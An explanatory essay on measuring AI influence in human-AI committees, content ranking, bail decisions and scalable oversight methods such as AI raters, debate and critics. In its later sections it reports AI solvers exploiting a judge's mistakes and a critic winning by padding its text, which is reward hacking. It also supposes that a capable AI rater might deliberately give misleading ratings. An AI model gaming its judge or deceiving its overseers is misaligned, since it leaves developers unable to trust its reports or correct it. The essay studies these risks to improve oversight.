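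All these figures treat votes as coin tosses. According to *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019), the index assumes that voters' preferences are independent and that every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely. These assumptions make sense for people designing a constitution, because they can't know what future voters will want. But *Voting in the European Union* cautions that the index measures only potential power. The index also takes the question on the ballot as given, so it doesn't measure control over the agenda.

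### What happens when the AI changes its answer?

In a real committee, some voting patterns are much more common than others. In the example, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and each person 75 per cent, so the people split three to two less often than they would if they voted by coin flip. A more realistic test keeps these accuracies and changes only the AI's answer.

When people judge alone, the committee is right 98.4 per cent of the time if the AI is right and 63.3 per cent if the AI is wrong. Switching the AI from wrong to right raises the chance of a right result by 35 percentage points. If each person copies the AI half the time, the same switch raises that chance by 93 points, from 6.9 to 99.9 per cent.

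| | Share of the votes | Banzhaf index | Effect of a switch if people judge alone | Effect if each copies the AI half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 29% | 62.5% | 35 points | 93 points |
| One person | 14% | 25% | 8 points | 2 points |

The formal weights are identical in the last two columns. Copying nearly triples the AI's influence and leaves each person with almost none.

Counting decisive votes would miss the influence the AI has when people copy it. If only the AI's two votes were changed after the copying was over, the result would change in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent when people judge alone. By that count, the AI seems to lose influence when people copy it, because its votes are rarely needed once people have moved to its side. But even if the committee dropped those votes and followed the majority of the five people, switching the AI's answer would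 still change the chance of a right result by 71 percentage points.

*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) distinguishes the two measures. A voter's "influence" is the chance that their vote is decisive. A voter's "effect" is how much more likely yes is to win when that voter says yes than when they say no. The two are equal if everyone votes independently, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, an observer who sits on a committee without a vote but usually persuades the members is never decisive but has a large effect, much like an AI that shows annotators its suggestions.

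In a large group, a voter's chance of being decisive can be much smaller than their effect, which is how much more often yes wins when they vote yes than when they vote no. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) compares the two measures under several patterns of voting. With 101 independent voters who toss fair coins, each is decisive about 8 per cent of the time, and the effect is also 8 points. If something sways the whole group before each vote, so that everyone has either a one in three or a two in three chance of voting yes, each voter is decisive only about once in 4,500 votes, but the effect is 33 points. Each voter is also on the winning side two thirds of the time.

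That example shows the weakness of measuring effects from past votes. No voter in it influences any other, and the 33 points come entirely from whatever swayed all the voters. Häggström and colleagues make the same point about a voter who always backs the candidate leading in the polls. A model that predicts raters' verdicts but never shows anyone its predictions would also have a large effect by this definition, but no influence. In the committee example, the 93 points count as influence only because people copy the AI by assumption. To measure influence in a real system, someone has to change the AI's answer and see what happens.

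### How much does each stage narrow the choice?

Neither measure covers items that never reach a vote. To account for those, an operator can count how many items remain after each stage. Miller and colleagues published these counts for X's Community Writer. Over four weeks in June 2026, 682,889 posts passed through its largest feed, and 946 of them received a Helpful note from the program.

Comparing the number of posts removed at each stage would be misleading. The AI removed nearly 99 per cent of all the posts that dropped out, but mainly because it went first and had far more posts to remove. A fairer unit is the bit, which stands for cutting the number of candidates in half. Going from 800 posts to 400 is one bit, and so is going from 8 to 4. The number of bits at each stage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of posts before it divided by the number after it. Miller and colleagues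 give only the counts, and the conversion to bits is a new calculation made here:

| Stage | Posts left | Share kept | Selection in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest feed | 682,889 | – | – |
| AI picks posts worth a note | 116,649 | 17% | 2.5 |
| AI drafts a note or declines | 76,787 | 66% | 0.6 |
| AI checks drafts and submits some | 8,981 | 12% | 3.1 |
| Ratings make a note Helpful | 946 | 11% | 3.2 |

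The AI stages account for about 6.2 bits and the rating stage for about 3.2, so by this measure the AI did about two thirds of the selecting, but there are several reasons not to treat that fraction as its share of control.

The AI's filters predict human ratings, so their selection partly reflects people's judgement. The first filter removed 83 per cent of all posts in the feed, but only 24 per cent of those that had a Helpful note written by a person. A filter that ignored people's judgement would have removed about the same share of both. Still, the 24 per cent that the first filter removed were posts for which people had found a note worth showing.

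Users' doubts also determine which posts enter the feed, before the calculation starts. The result depends heavily on this starting point. If X doubled the feed by adding posts that nobody could want to correct, the AI would be credited with one more bit for removing them, but the published notes would be the same. In the smallest feed, where several users had explicitly requested a note on each post, the AI submitted notes on 1,969 of the 8,613 posts it had not yet covered, and 206 got a Helpful note. In that feed, the AI stages account for only 2.1 bits and the rating stage for 3.3.

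Not all the selection at the rating stage comes from people's judgements. Many notes fail there because too few people rated them. The table also counts notes that the AI withdrew early as losses at this stage, although a model made the final choice.

The bits show where the narrowing happens, which helps an operator decide what to check first, but they don't show whose preferences the narrowing served.

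### How much does the AI's answer leave open?

When a person sees an AI's answer and then decides, another measure asks how well the answer predicts the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed it to study human control of systems such as autonomous weapons. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A decision that could equally well be yes or no has an entropy of 1, and a decision that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Y is the AI's answer and Z is the final decision, the person's responsibility is:

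responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the AI's answer, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's responsibility ranges from 0, when the AI's answer settles the decision, to 1, when the decision has no connection with the answer.

Suppose an AI approves half of all items and a person overrules it on one item in ten, equally often in each direction. If we don't know the AI's answer, approval and rejection are equally likely, and the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If we know the answer, we can predict the decision 90 per cent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the person's responsibility is 47 per cent. If the person overruled the AI on only one item in a hundred, their responsibility would be 8 per cent.

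Douer and Meyer used the formula to calculate how much responsibility a perfectly rational person would have. It depends on how well the person and the machine can each tell a real target from a false one. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the person, the person's responsibility falls below 20 per cent, even with full authority to overrule the machine. The share can be higher if the two have different goals. When the machine is three times as good but weighs false alarms and missed targets very differently from the person, the person's share can reach 40 to 50 per cent, because a rational person would rely on the machine less.

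Real people don't always defer to a machine when they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested 60 students on a simulated factory inspection. The students judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether it represented a faulty item, and a coloured light showed the machine's classification. The task was easier for half the students, and everyone worked with both a good machine, which classified 87 per cent of items correctly, and a poor one, which classified 69 per cent correctly.

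| Student's own ability | Machine | Best level of responsibility | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% |

Students with the harder task and the good machine took almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. They were less accurate than the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. More human influence was therefore a sign of worse decisions, and a regulator who required a minimum level of human influence could make results worse.

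The formula also gives misleading results in some cases. It assigns full responsibility to a person who ignores the AI and flips a coin, but none to a person who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends, because the AI's recommendation then predicts every decision.

The formula can also miss laundering altogether. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of candidates, an AI that recommended the man every time changed the result from a majority of women to a majority of men. Because the AI's answer never varied, it can't help predict how the results differ from pair to pair. The formula would therefore give people 100 per cent of the responsibility, although the AI had reversed the overall result.

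The measure is an average over many decisions and assumes that the person and the machine don't change over time. For a single decision, Douer and Meyer describe an older formula in which a voter's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other voters who would have to change their votes to make that voter decisive. If the AI and all five people on the committee vote yes, two people would have to switch before the AI became decisive, so its responsibility is one third. Each person's responsibility is also one third, because the AI and one other person would have to switch. The AI's extra vote makes no difference to its responsibility for a unanimous decision.

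### Hiding, replacing and reordering the AI's output

The most direct way to find out what an AI changes is to hide its output in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require a cash payment. A risk tool scores the person from nine facts about age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half.

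| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without cash | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation about 75 per cent of the time when they saw it and 70 per cent of the time when they did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An audit of only the assisted cases would have greatly overstated the tool's influence. An audit of how often judges required cash would have shown no influence, because the rate was about 25 per cent with or without the recommendation. The tool made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

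The same data show how much the entropy measure can overstate a tool's influence. For the cases in the table, the formula gives judges 83 per cent of the responsibility when they saw the tool's recommendation. When they didn't see it, the figure should be 100 per cent, but the formula gives 91. The judges' decisions and the tool's recommendations were both based partly on people's criminal records, so the recommendations helped predict the decisions even when they could not have affected them. About half of the tool's apparent share in the assisted cases may therefore come from this overlap rather than from any influence on the judges.

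The recommendation didn't make judges' decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse on missed court dates and violent crime, two of the three outcomes it predicts. This was mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The small effect is typical of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

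A researcher can also keep the AI's list and change its order. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to select up to three they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. The researchers rotated the list instead of shuffling it, so that each post kept nearly the same neighbours and an unusually good or bad neighbour wouldn't distort the comparison.

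Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would select it by about 40 per cent. Yet people rarely named position as a reason for their choices, so an operator can't measure this influence by asking users. As in the artificial music market, the order affected which items people chose to look at but not their opinion of each one, which here meant how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post. Hiding the vote counts made no significant difference, perhaps because all the posts were already popular.

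A field experiment can measure what happens over months of normal use, which screenshots can't show. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports one conducted in 2024 with 9,386 adult social media users. Some kept their platform's default ranking, and others got one of five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce political polarization. The researchers tracked what participants saw and did on the platforms and surveyed their political attitudes. This design measures how changing the ranking affects users, including in ways they don't notice.

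Assigning people at random works less well when everyone's votes lead to one shared result. If half of X's raters saw a note higher in their list, their extra ratings would help decide whether the other half also saw it under the post, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Randomising the items works better, as Glenski and Weninger did when their program voted on randomly chosen Reddit posts.

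The Community Writer normally submits one note per post, but on a random 10 per cent of posts it is already allowed to submit a second, written by its other model. Comparing those posts with the rest could show whether giving raters more choice changes the outcome. X could test the filter that picks posts in a similar way, by letting through a random 1 per cent of the posts it rejects. In June 2026 that would have added about 200 posts a day. If raters approved notes on many of them, the filter would be imposing preferences that raters don't share, whereas if they approved almost none, it would mostly be saving people's time.

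### When people and AI agents vote together

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI a large share of the votes in choosing the top scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top research questions for 2026. Six language models each proposed 100 candidates for each list, then voted to cut each list from 600 to 100. Next, 30 graduate-level researchers and 70 AI agents with different simulated backgrounds cut each list to 30. Finally, ten professors and 30 agents chose ten from each list, with a professor's vote counting seven times as much as an agent's.

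People therefore had none of the formal weight in the first round, 30 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the final round. If the 70 agents had all backed the same 30 candidates in the second round, human votes could not have stopped any of those candidates. That is a serious possibility, because every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5. The agents' different backgrounds may have produced some variety, but they could still share the model's errors.

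Zhao and colleagues compared how people and agents voted on artificial intelligence using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their votes in the same way and grows as they differ. In the final round, the distance was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. One proposed question, about how to build common standards for evaluating AI, got seven votes from the professors and none from the agents. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI can recognise past achievements much as experts do, but that people are still needed to judge which questions matter for the future.

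The distance between the professors' and agents' votes is useful evidence of how much they agree, but it can't show which side decided the lists. Suppose candidate A gets votes from 8 professors and 10 agents, and candidate B from 4 professors and 20 agents. If each professor's vote counts seven times and each agent's once, A wins by 66 to 48. If the agents' votes counted seven times and the professors' once, B would win by 144 to 78. The distance is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how much each vote counts.

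Close agreement is even harder to interpret. If professors and agents support the same candidates, removing either group's votes might not change the list, so neither group would have made much difference in that round. Both would still be choosing from candidates that AI had written and filtered. People had no part in cutting the 600 candidates to 100, which accounts for 2.6 of the 5.9 bits of selection between the first pool and the final ten.

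The researchers would learn more by recounting without the agents' votes to see how many of the final ten change, then doing the same without the people's votes. For the earlier rounds, they could let experts add their own candidates, or show the professors some of the 500 rejected ones.

### What an operator would need to log

Most of these measures are easy to calculate if the operator has kept the right records, and impossible to reconstruct if not:

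| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Every item the AI considered, with its scores and the version of the model | What voters never had a chance to approve |
| Who saw each item, when and in what position, including people who didn't vote | Whether an item failed because people disliked it or because few saw it |
| What AI output each voter saw, and any answer they gave beforehand | How far the AI moved their judgement |
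| Each vote, with its time and weight | Whether the result would change without certain votes |
| Items the AI withdrew or revised, with the votes received by then | How much of the final selection was the AI's |
| The scoring code and settings in use at the time | Whether others can reproduce the result |
| Any random changes, and the chance each item had of receiving them | What the AI caused |

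Researchers can already measure some of this in Community Notes because X publishes its ratings and scoring code. De and colleagues ran the official algorithm on the programme's whole history up to May 5, 2026, and recorded the exact version of the code they used. Researchers could rerun it without a particular group of raters to see which notes would change status. But a rerun keeps all the other ratings fixed, whereas in reality a note with fewer early ratings might also have reached fewer people.

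The factor in the second row of the table is easy to overlook and can change a study's conclusion. In Li and Bakker's trial of an AI note writer, 20.9 per cent of people's notes with at least ten ratings were displayed, compared with 18.7 per cent of the AI's. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares were 27.0 per cent for people and 27.9 per cent for the AI, which is no clear difference. The number of ratings also doesn't show how many people saw a note and chose not to rate it.

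Each time a post appears in a feed, the Community Writer saves the data it has on that post, such as its views and replies. Miller and colleagues do this so that the next model trains on what was known at the time. An auditor needs the same data to judge the AI's filter. A post that the filter dropped at 200 views may have a million a week later, and judging the filter by the later figure would make a reasonable choice look like bias.

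## What does this mean for overseeing advanced AI?

A reader who doubts a Community Note can open its sources. Long research reports and large computer programs, which AI systems now produce, are much harder to check. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided. Many of these methods use one AI to help judge another, which raises the question of how much of the verdict still comes from people.

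### Where AI raters come in

Developers use human ratings to train and test models, and they increasingly have AI do some of the rating to save time and money.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges another model's answers, and its verdicts serve as the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think this could become the main way to train models on tasks with no answer key, and that developers might naturally use an older model to judge its successor. AI can also select the training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data set in which people verify a small core of examples. Models then label many more, and two further models help choose which to keep, without further human supervision. In other projects, people still give the ratings, but an AI assistant helps them by finding evidence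 or pointing out flaws.

A developer who combines these methods can truthfully report that human judgement guided the training, even if people saw only a small fraction of the answers, chosen by an AI. The next model then learns from any mistakes that got through.

### When people judge only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system at Google DeepMind sends people the sentences its AI rater is unsure about. They tested whether this combination does better than the AI or the human raters alone. The 1,918 test sentences came from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned about each claim before giving a verdict. The human raters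 came from Prolific and had no special skill in fact-checking.

The AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote 80.6 per cent. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same majority, which would still leave people behind the AI.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was .62 or lower, the human majority was instead more accurate than the AI, at 71.3 per cent to 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, a gain of about 30 sentences over the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the .62 threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

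They then tried to help people with the uncertain sentences. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection from the AI's output. These are the results for individual raters in three of the groups:

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
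| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures. People who saw the AI's reasoning and labels relied on them too much, so their accuracy rose most when the AI was right and fell most when it was wrong. Showing the label with a confidence score, but no evidence, also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. On-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent this, and neither did a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of people who were at least 80 per cent accurate.

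Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. In a further run, the researchers showed this evidence to enough people to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the uncertain sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Part of that improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

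A later round supports that suspicion. The raters had more experience by then, and unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The combined system reached 90.3 per cent when people worked unaided and 90.5 per cent when they saw the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the AI's full output, with labels and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. An organisation that tests an assistant on new raters would therefore have to test it again once those raters have more experience.

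### Who steers the fact-checking system?

People judged about 15 per cent of the sentences, but the published accuracies imply that their votes in the first, unaided version changed only 30 to 191 labels, or 2 to 10 per cent of the total.

The AI's uncertainty also determined which of its mistakes people could correct. Of its roughly 236 errors, 111 were among the 280 sentences it was unsure about and 125 were among those it settled itself, so more than half never reached a human rater. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the system would have been right only 93.5 per cent of the time.

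The errors that stay hidden are likely to be systematic, because the AI's confidence depends on how consistent its answers are. If the AI always favors the same unreliable kind of website, its answers will be consistent, and the system will treat the wrong answer as settled.

The AI was right on about 92 per cent of the settled sentences and the human majority on about 82 per cent (or 87, using the figure in the appendix), so replacing the AI's verdicts with people's would have added more errors than it removed.

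### Would a second AI catch the confident errors?

A second AI rater could check every settled case cheaply, but it would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models and measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

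The same researchers found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model, for example, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was better at the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests this happens partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

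More recent models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that level, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent if their errors were independent.

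To show how much evidence a panel of judges really provides, Hossain and colleagues convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to only 1.4. Ignoring this correlation can produce false confidence in test results. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons on one data set, the difference between two sets of answers looked statistically significant when the test treated every AI vote as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

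Adding different models makes a panel's votes more independent, but it can reduce accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. This effective number of judges measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict which panel will be right more often.

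*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to testing whether another AI would catch confident errors. It studied two cheap models that grade answers and report their confidence, and had larger language models grade the same answers. The larger models repeated one cheap model's most confident errors 96 per cent of the time and the other's 87 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have matched about half the time. Some of these "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions among the human graders, which none of the models could have known.

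Because the judges shared so many mistakes, sending uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers picked the threshold with hindsight. That limit applies to AI judges, and people may share fewer of the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues' first experiment collected human verdicts on all 1,918 sentences, so its data could show how many of the 125 confident errors people would have caught.

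### Choosing which preferences people label

Much of the data for training language models consists of preference labels, each recording which of two answers is better. Routing can save a lot of the human work of producing these labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels, on one data set of chatbot answers and one of summaries.

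In their method, a language model first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels to predict which answer is better. The system then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. It keeps the labels with strong agreement. People check the pairs where agreement is weak or the two conflict, except in the most extreme conflicts, where the system reverses the label without human review. The system then retrains the reward model on the improved data and repeats the process.

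The reduction in human votes depends on the AI's mistakes looking unusual. Suppose the language model ranks longer answers higher whether or not they are better. The reward model learns the same bias from those labels, so the two agree strongly and almost none of those pairs go to people. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the pairs on which the models strongly agree, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. Such a sample could reveal that the AI had badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a mild bias.

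Developers can also use human labels to measure the AI's errors and correct its bias across the whole data set, rather than counting those labels as a few extra votes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that this trains better models than simply mixing human and AI labels.

### Critics and debate

Another approach is to give the judge better arguments. One way is to have an AI critic look for flaws in another AI's answer. Another is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

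In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It started below half partly because the researchers made sure that about half the participants held a mistaken belief about the topic.

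Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement. However, the adviser had to argue for the false statement half the time, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would reject makes this baseline artificially weak. The comparison therefore favours debate.

A debate followed by a vote did better. When the researchers combined individual answers into group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A simple majority vote reached 62.5 per cent. People who discussed the debate in groups were no more accurate afterwards (62.2 per cent) than before (63.0 per cent). Discussing it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, brought no significant gain either. So in this experiment, people benefited from hearing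 both sides and then judging separately.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant gain and may have got worse. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

Jain and colleagues had less success with debate. One group saw two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts and was slightly less accurate than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The format gave people a lot to read, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. The raters could also search the web, so they needed the arguments less than someone facing an unfamiliar topic with no other source.

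Debate also exposes people to persuasion unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon, fallacies and extra length moved 369 human judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

A single critic may give an AI judge most of the benefit of a longer debate. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles with checkable answers. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the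 critic's objection as an opinion to summarise.

Kenton and colleagues went further and used a critic during training. One AI solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while the share of problems it solved fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6. But the critic could exploit the judge too, and it won almost every time by writing more until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

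These training results come from AI judges, so they can't show how well human judges would resist the same pressure. A critic also has some agenda control, since it chooses which flaws the judge considers. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues used the same model for the solver and critic. If both sides share a blind spot, both may fail to raise the flaw. That risk is an inference from the work on shared errors, and neither experiment measured it.

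### Design choices and what they cost

**People should judge before they see the AI's answer.** This has good support from other tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, separate judgements with a tiebreaker beat AI advice on all ten data sets, though they did worse when the AI was wrong. A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) illustrates how an organisation might lose sight of disagreement if people see the AI's answer first. Four reviewers who saw the same AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but an editor can learn little from such similar ratings about where reviewers would have disagreed. The drawback of judging first is that people must do the whole task themselves, and a second person must settle disagreements. If the task is too hard for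 people to attempt unaided, their first judgement may be of little use.

**Check a random sample of what the AI settled or discarded.** Statisticians have worked out how to use such a sample to correct an AI rater's average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected score = average AI score − average of (AI score − human score) in the sample

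Suppose an AI rater approves 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. People check a random sample of 200 and approve 70 per cent, while the AI approved 78 per cent of the same 200. The AI's rate on the sample was 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from its overall rate gives a corrected approval rate of 72 per cent for all 10,000 answers.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings this takes. If the AI's ratings explain 70 per cent of the variation in people's, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Adding more AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed for that precision below 60. Collecting more human ratings where the AI predicts people poorly also helps, as long as the calculation allows for the unequal chances of selection. The correction becomes unreliable with very few human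 labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't change the other AI labels. It can also miss rare problems. If an AI rater goes wrong on a type of answer that makes up 1 per cent of the total, a random sample of 200 will include only about two such answers. Most checks will find no error. In the DeepMind data, the AI was wrong on about one in 13 settled sentences, compared with two in five uncertain ones. Experts would have to do the checking, because the ordinary human raters were less accurate than the AI on the settled cases. Sampling what an AI discarded before labelling should work the same way, but that is an inference from these results.

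One option is to **show people evidence without the AI's verdict**. In the DeepMind study, this helped inexperienced people without making them rely on the AI too much. But each item takes longer, and the benefit may disappear with practice. The AI also still chooses which quotations people see, and a biased selection could lead them to its conclusion without stating it. It would be sensible to let people search for themselves, as the DeepMind raters could.

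**Developers could publish how much influence people and the AI each had.** They could report the share of items that people judged, the share of labels people changed, the error rate in a random sample of settled items, and the effective number of AI judges. Methods for calculating these figures exist, but the claim that publishing them would improve oversight is an inference. Some measures require an experiment, such as hiding the AI's answer from people in randomly chosen cases, which may make the verdicts in those cases less accurate. Detailed figures could also help someone manipulate the system by revealing which cases nobody checks.

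### Could more human influence make oversight worse?

Where AI raters are better than people, giving people more of the decisions lowers accuracy. In the DeepMind study, having the human majority judge every sentence would have produced about 136 more errors than using the AI alone. That AI rater used a model that is now old. With a better model, people would probably have an advantage on fewer sentences, and perhaps none. Someone who cares only about correct labels could reasonably conclude that people should stop voting on individual items and spend their time writing the rules and testing the AI raters.

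Jain and colleagues accept that people's role will change but give several reasons to keep them involved, including that people and AI have different weaknesses. This matters most in training, where the model searches for answers its judge wrongly approves, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. An AI judge that starts out more accurate than people can therefore become less reliable during training. A person who makes different mistakes might block some of those answers. Nobody in these studies trained a model against a mixed panel of people and AI, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

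Another reason is that a capable AI rater might deliberately give misleading ratings, even if it was accurate on past tests. Only a check that doesn't depend on the same AI could reveal this.

The third reason applies to questions of value. Jain and colleagues argue that people are right by definition about what they want. That is true of people's considered wishes, but a tired rater's quick choice between two long answers may not reflect even that rater's own wishes, let alone everyone else's. An AI might predict those wishes better than the rater's choice does, but developers would still have to ask people to find out.

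On factual questions, judging whether human votes help requires a trustworthy answer to compare them with. The DeepMind researchers could calculate that people helped on 280 sentences because trained fact-checkers had already judged all 1,918. They expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. When even experts can't tell which answer is right, a developer could still measure how often people overrule the AI, but not whether they were right to.
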